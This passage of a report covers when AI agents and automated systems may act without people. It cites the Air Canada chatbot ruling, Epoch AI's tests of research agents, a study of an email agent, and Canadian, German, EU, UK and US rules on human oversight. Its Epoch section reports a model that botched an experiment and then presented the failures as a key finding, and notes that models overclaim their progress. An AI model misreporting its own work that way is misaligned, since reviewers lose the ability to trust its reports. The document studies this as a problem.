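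If an agent pays a refund it shouldn't have, the shop loses money but can find the payment in its accounts. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund also loses money and may leave without complaining. The shop would never find these wrongful refusals by sampling only the refunds it paid, so it should sample refusals as well.

A refund cap also doesn't limit what an agent promises. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a tribunal in British Columbia, concerned a chatbot that gave a customer the wrong policy. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that travelers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days. The airline refused because, under the policy on another page of its website,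 the discount didn't apply after travel.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. The airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

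The ruling is narrower than people sometimes assume. Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement that someone reasonably relied on. Rivers didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada also failed to submit the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company with clear terms might do better. Business Law Today notes that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court, but still treats it as a reminder that companies remain liable for what their AI tools do.

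The chatbot never paid anyone, so Air Canada would have lost this case even if it had capped the chatbot's refunds at zero. If the same wrong answer had led 1,000 travelers to buy similar tickets, the damages would have been about $650,000.

A company can reduce this risk by having its agent quote the current policy word for word and make specific offers only through a tool that checks whether the customer qualifies. The agent can still misdescribe the policy when it paraphrases, so someone also needs to read a sample of conversations. Limits on payments are easier to enforce because software can refuse a payment before it goes through, whereas a chat message has already reached the customer by the time anyone reviews it.

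### Research that takes an expert to check

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six models met that standard, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round with slightly older models, in which the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met an average of 65% of the requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones that called for judgment.

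Work that scores 65% may still be far from usable, because the missing requirements may be the hardest ones. For example, the models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could carry out. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if a person had submitted it. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but set their limit on text length so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities.

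A reviewer who read only the write-up could easily accept that finding. To catch the mistake, they would have to look at the failed runs and know enough about such experiments to suspect the limit. In ordinary programming, a test often exposes a fault even when nobody understands its cause, but no such test existed for this conclusion.

Checking can use up much of the time an agent saves. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes a study involving Google, Google DeepMind and MIT in which scientists saved significant time with AI but spent some of it checking the outputs. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours, and half of an agent's drafts need four hours of repair. The agent saves seven hours on average if checking a draft takes one hour, but only two if checking takes six. With so little time saved, the researcher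 may be tempted to check less carefully.

An agent's account of its work is a poor substitute for checking that work. In October, Epoch AI answered the question *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* with "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise."

A research agent can still have considerable freedom in the early stages to read, search, write drafts and run experiments within a computing budget, because a bad draft harms nobody until someone relies on it. A reviewer should check the conclusion just before anyone relies on it, and should see the data and the method as well as the summary.

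An agent can have more authority in research that is easy to check. Zhou's team at Nuro lets agents work overnight to improve scores in its tests of self-driving software, since each experiment produces a number that shows whether the last change helped. The team would still need to confirm the improvement on cases the agent hadn't used, in case it had raised the score without improving the driving. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from Epoch's test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step, and a person can see at a glance if a chart is wrong.

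These settings will need frequent revision. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how agents performed on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human evaluators compared each agent's work with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the test first came out, and on 15.8% by July 2026. Despite this rapid improvement, a client who accepted every project from the best agent would still have received inferior work about five times in six.

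### What workers and users want

Some people want to stay involved in work that an agent could do alone. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), Shao and colleagues at Stanford University surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about tasks from their own jobs. Their five-level Human Agency Scale ran from H1, where the AI does the task alone, to H5, where the task depends on a person throughout. In 47 of the occupations, workers most often preferred H3, an equal partnership. Workers favored automating 46% of the tasks, most often to free up time for more valuable work.

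The survey took place in early 2025, before most workers had used an agent, and some may have changed their minds since. The scale also measures how much of the work a person wants to share, not what an agent may do without permission. An accountant might be glad to let an agent prepare a whole tax return, which is close to H1, and still insist on approving it before the agent files it.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), a small study, looked at permission more directly. Twenty computer science students completed five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, the agent that Yue had connected to an inbox. After each task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

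| Task | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The email stands out for its lower trust, although the researchers had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task. They suggest that what matters to users is whether an action is irreversible and visible to others. The comparison doesn't quite establish this, because in the assignment task the agent only identified the right file, which the student could still check. The students also rated the email as the least successful of the five results, at 3.70, which could partly explain the lower trust. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first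 time they saw the agent do something that affected another person.

Although the students had told the agent to send the email, all 20 objected that it did so without a preview or a confirmation step. One wrote that there should be a safeguard before final actions even though "I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written". Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", in which a user accepts that the agent did the work competently but wishes it had asked first.

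The majority decisions of the three students who labeled scenarios for *DelegationBench*, by contrast, didn't depend on whether other people would see the result. But those students were judging written descriptions, while the students using OpenClaw watched a message go out under their own name. So if a company asks its staff which actions need approval before they have used an agent, their answers may be more permissive than they would be after a week of real use.

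Fifteen of the 20 students asked for previews before the agent acts, making this the most popular safeguard. Few would have needed a preview of every action. Eight were surprised that the agent had saved the two-day schedule as a file without telling them, but a notice afterward would have been enough, since they could delete the file.

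## What the law reserves for people in medicine, insurance and public decisions

A company can decide for itself whether its agent must show a preview before sending an email, but when software decides whether someone gets a benefit or an operation, the law may settle who has the final say. Most of these laws cover automated decisions in general and don't mention AI agents, so they apply to a simple scoring program as well as to an agent that reads a file, reaches a decision and sends the letter. Some require a person to be involved when the decision greatly affects someone's life, others when it takes judgment or would deny a request.

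### Canada's impact levels

Canadian federal departments must score an automated system before using it for administrative decisions, meaning decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The score puts the system at one of four impact levels. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* set these rules for the four levels.

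| Level | Likely effects | Who may make the final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | Nobody in particular |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible | The system | Nobody in particular |
| III | High, hard to reverse | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

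The government has since amended the directive. A consultation draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the division between Levels II and III. It added that people should be able to override the system at every level, and that departments should record overrides and use them to find faults. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, last updated in May 2026, confirms that human involvement still increases with the level.

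The tool has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. Level II starts at 26% of the maximum and Level III at 51%, or about 86 points. Questions about data carry up to 55 points, slightly more than the 52 for the decision's impact. A project that scored the maximum for its impact, type of decision and general risks, and none elsewhere, would have 82 points and fall in Level II. That is unlikely, since almost any real system would also score points for its data and design, but the score still only loosely measures how badly a wrong decision could hurt someone.

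A department can also cut its risk score by 15% if it earns at least 80% of the points on a separate set of questions about safeguards such as consultation, audit trails and privacy protection. That could take a project from 100 points (59%, Level III) to 85 (50%, Level II), where a person no longer has to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the true one. A team that hasn't studied how long the effects of a wrong decision last would therefore get a lower score than one that has found they last for years.

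### Scoring one benefits decision

Employment Insurance pays Canadians who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. These recalculations number about 300,000 a year and passed 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada trained a model on past claims to predict whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. It could then close the claims with no predicted change and send officers the rest. The department's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored the system as follows.

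| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Without the system, service would be slow or inefficient | 2 |
| The decision concerns social assistance | 1 |
| The system contributes to decisions but doesn't replace the officer | 2 |
| The effects are reversible and brief | 2 |
| Little or no effect on rights, dignity, health, finances or the environment | 5 |
| It uses personal data to make decisions about the same people | 6 |
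| It combines data from several sources | 4 |
| It connects to other computer systems | 4 |
| Security, control and collection of the data | 4 |
| **Total** | **30** |

The result was Level I, so the system could decide without a person. On today's scale, 30 points would be 18%, which is still Level I, although some of the questions have changed.

More than half of the points came from the data. The main danger, closing the claim of someone who is owed money, added only one point under finances. The department said the model was 90% accurate at identifying unchanged claims. Employment and Social Development Canada, which had assessed a similar model earlier, estimated that a person wrongly marked "no change" would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900. If the system closed 100,000 claims, 10% of them wrongly, and half of the people affected were underpaid, those underpaid would lose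 about $4.5 million in total. The questionnaire rates the effect on individuals, so it counts a small loss as small even when thousands of people bear it.

The earlier assessment also estimated a chance of about 10% that a recalculation changes anything, so a program that labeled every claim "no change" would be right about 90% of the time. If the model's 90% figure is the share of its "no change" labels that are correct, it doesn't show that the model does better than closing every claim unread.

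That earlier model scored only 27 points but was rated Level II, on an older version of the questionnaire. The department had answered that the area was under intense public scrutiny and that the system replaced a human decision. In the later assessment, it answered no to the question about scrutiny and described the system as partial automation. Neither level required a person to make the final decision, but Level II required an outside expert's review and a public notice, which Level I did not. Officers check random samples of the closed claims and recalculate if a claimant inquires, but a claimant who never hears about the closure has little reason to inquire.

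### When the law leaves nothing to judge

The Canadian rules also cover software that only informs an official. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* includes any system that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of the client's file. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026) describes one such tool, which summarizes the medical and service records in veterans' disability claims and links each point to the original document. Staff make every decision, but an officer may never look for an old injury that the summary leaves out.

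Software that only applies a fixed legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18, is out of scope because it replaces no judgment. Germany uses a similar distinction to decide what software may do alone. Under section 35a of its federal Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, VwVfG), an authority may issue a fully automated administrative act only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met, as when an authority "may" let someone pay in installments. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is room for judgment about whether the conditions are met, as in grading an exam.

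Germany's household fee for public broadcasting illustrates both conditions. A provision reproduced in Bavaria's collection of laws, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, lets broadcasters issue fee notices automatically, again only where no discretion or room for judgment exists. If a household owes for six months, the rules determine the amount.

The facts can still be wrong. When the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg (2021) adopted the state's own section 35a, it also required authorities to consider facts that a person reports and the automatic process would miss. If someone is billed for a flat they left in March and says so, the authority has to take that into account.

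The German test ignores the size of the effect. A large charge set by a formula can be fully automatic, but forgiving a €20 late fee can't be if the official has a choice. Canada would tend to allow full automation for the late fee but not for the large charge. The German rule is easier to apply, since a lawyer can usually tell from the statute whether an official has a choice, and nobody has to estimate harm. But it keeps people involved in many small decisions where they may do little good. That may be one reason for a bill before the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, which would add a sentence that allows fully automatic administrative acts and contains neither condition.

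### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions needed for a contract, authorized by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

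Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it would hardly ever apply if an official who clicks "confirm" three hundred times a day counted as a decision-maker. The Spanish data protection agency's guidance, AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, therefore looks at whether the person has the authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence to decide. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score, even though the lender makes the final choice.

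The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it with new rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if no person is meaningfully involved. Organizations may make significant decisions this way on most legal grounds, as long as they tell people, let them comment, and offer human intervention and a way to contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, states in *Your rights relating to decisions being made about you without human involvement* that all the Act's data protection provisions are in force.

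The reform moves much of the human involvement from before the decision to after it, and only for people who ask. It still depends on what counts as meaningful human involvement. The regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on that question on March 31, 2026, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton. The ICO has found "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement" among organizations.

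Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including systems that assess eligibility for public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. The Act also requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, as *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* explains. Article 14 has a special rule for remote biometric identification, but otherwise it doesn't require a person to confirm each decision. The requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so an organization needs to check which date now applies.

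These rules can lead to different conclusions about the same decision. Suppose a public office's software refuses a trader a permit for a market stall after judging that the stall would block the pavement.

| Rule | Could the software refuse alone? |
|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Yes at Levels I and II, no at III and IV |
| Section 35a in Germany | No, if the law leaves the office a choice |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Only under an exception, most likely a law that authorizes it |
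| UK law since 2025 | Yes, if the trader is told and can have a person intervene |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Probably not covered, since such permits aren't on the high-risk list |

### Software that may approve but not refuse

Some health insurance rules let software approve treatment but leave denials to a clinician. California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that use AI or other software to review whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. A licensed physician or other qualified professional must decide whether the treatment is necessary after considering the patient's history and the requesting doctor's recommendation. Because the ban names only unfavorable outcomes, people read the law as letting software approve requests. But the sentence about who determines medical necessity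 is broader, so a cautious insurer might want legal advice before automating approvals.

Medicare, the US public insurance program for older and disabled people, has a similar arrangement in its WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) model. Under the plan Medicare announced in 2025, technology companies in six states use AI to screen requests for services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Requests that meet the criteria can go through quickly, but a licensed clinician must review any request before the company recommends against payment.

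The effect of such a rule depends on the clinician. Suppose patients make 1,000 requests, 900 necessary and 100 not. The software wrongly flags 10% of the necessary ones for refusal and wrongly approves 20% of the others. It therefore flags 170 requests, 90 of which are for necessary treatment. The table assumes the clinician upholds every correct refusal. Its appeal figures come from the health research group KFF and cover Medicare Advantage, the privately run part of Medicare. In 2023 patients appealed 11.7% of its refusals, and insurers overturned 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part.

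| Arrangement | Necessary treatments refused | Unnecessary treatments approved |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides, with no appeal | 90 | 20 |
| Software decides, and patients can appeal | 81 | 20 |
| Clinician reviews refusals and catches 13.6% of the errors | 78 | 20 |
| Clinician reviews refusals and catches 90% | 9 | 20 |

A careful clinician prevents most of the wrongful refusals. A clinician who catches errors only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands does little more good than a right of appeal. There is some reason to expect clinicians to do better than that, because more than half of the flags in this example are mistakes, and finding errors so often should keep them reading the requests.

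No arrangement in the table changes the 20 wrongful approvals, because nobody reviews them. Some only waste money, but an unnecessary knee operation can also injure the patient. An insurer could find these errors by checking a sample of approvals. Patients whose requests the software flags also wait longer, including the 90 who should have been approved quickly. People can be denied money they are owed without a formal refusal, as when the Canadian model marks an old claim "no change" and a person who was owed more gets nothing.

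The rule that a clinician must review refusals makes most sense where the organization has a reason to refuse too often, as an insurer does because it usually saves money when it doesn't pay. The rule also makes refusals more expensive than approvals, because they take a clinician's time. WISeR weakens this protection by paying the technology companies a share of the spending they prevent, so the reviewing clinician works for a business that earns more from refusals. Audits by someone who doesn't profit from refusals would be a better check on those companies than a second signature from their own staff.

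In other work, approving a request is the dangerous decision. The AI in Utah's prescription pilot may also approve a renewal but not permanently refuse one, which protects patients' access to medicine. But when a patient should have stopped taking a drug, the risk comes entirely from approving the renewal, which the AI is allowed to do.

### Which public tasks suit "artificial discretion"

Laws like section 35a are based on the assumption that software should not be used for decisions that require judgment. In *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance*, Young, Bullock and Lecy (2019) questioned whether the separation has to be so strict. They defined discretion as carrying out tasks that require nontrivial decisions, and artificial discretion as using AI to do or assist such tasks in place of an official's unaided judgment. They then compared artificial and human discretion across tasks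 that differ in how specific they are and how complex their setting is.

Software seems best suited to tasks whose requirements officials can state precisely and whose setting is stable, such as checking whether a form matches a tax record. It is poorly suited to deciding whether a child is safe at home, because what matters differs from family to family and a caseworker may notice it only by visiting. For the many tasks in between, software might sort cases or suggest an answer while an official decides.

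Young and colleagues expected artificial discretion to handle more cases, cost less and sometimes improve quality. They were more worried about whether it would be equitable, whether managers could control it, and whether the public would accept it. A biased model would repeat its bias in every office that used it.

The Dutch data protection authority says in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) that the more a responsible decision relies on human insight, experience or intuition, the less suitable it is for an algorithm alone. Its example is a civil servant who used to assess a family's finances by talking with them at home. When software replaces that conversation with data, it can change what the decision is about, even if an official still signs it.

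A task that is easy to specify can still be unsafe to automate. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income over the year, which is simple arithmetic. The method was unlawful because many people's income varied from one fortnight to the next. A rule that bars automation only where a decision requires judgment would have allowed it. The German rule also requires a law to permit the automation, which gives lawmakers a chance to question the method before anyone uses it, but only if they look at how the calculation works.

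### Whether required oversight helps

Ben Green (2022) made the best-known case against relying on people to supervise public algorithms, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green surveyed 41 policies that called for such oversight. Some restricted decisions made solely by software, some required that officials keep discretion to override it, and some required meaningful human input.

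His first objection was that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them. Experiments had found that they struggle to tell when an algorithm is wrong, and that their overrides can make decisions less accurate or less fair. The later tests of people approving agents' actions are consistent with this.

His second objection was that the requirement itself does harm. An agency can adopt a poor system on the grounds that an official will correct it, then blame the official when that doesn't happen. *When is a decision automated* describes governments defending systems by arguing that the tool doesn't make the final decision, as the UK did over an algorithm for sorting visa applications. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which led the government to resign in 2021, a risk-scoring system helped determine whom officials pursued, though it didn't make the decisions.

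Green proposed replacing this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

There are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price list other roles, such as giving reasons, respecting the dignity of the person affected and taking responsibility. A claimant may reasonably want to explain their situation to somebody, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. This is a good argument for human contact, but it doesn't justify a policy that relies on the person to catch mistakes. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to say which role the person is supposed to fill.

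Another answer is that oversight fails because organizations set it up badly. The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, accepts in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a person isn't enough, and looks for the conditions under which one helps. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes one of the report's examples, in which advisers could override a system's classifications but workload and pressure often prevented them from doing so. More time and support could plausibly have helped them. Green would presumably reply that the agency should demonstrate this before relying on the advisers.

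In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report later experiments in the Netherlands. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert, which is evidence against a special deference to machines. In one of the studies, though, participants followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype. That pattern didn't appear among 1,345 civil servants tested shortly after the childcare scandal. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination.

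*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a 2025 study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, provides stronger support for Green. In its experiment, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair, so their oversight didn't remove the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias but still reflected their own prejudices. In this experiment, improving the system reduced discrimination more than having people oversee a discriminatory one.

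Canada's rules already include some of what Green wanted. Departments must publish their assessments, and higher-impact systems need outside review and senior approval. But the Employment Insurance system received two points on Canada's questionnaire for letting officers override it and one for logging the overrides, and no question covered whether officers notice when the model is wrong. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) comes closer to covering this, recommending that organizations measure how many errors their overseers detect and how often they override the system. The override rate is hard to interpret without the number of errors detected, because a low rate could mean that the system is rarely wrong or that officers are inattentive.
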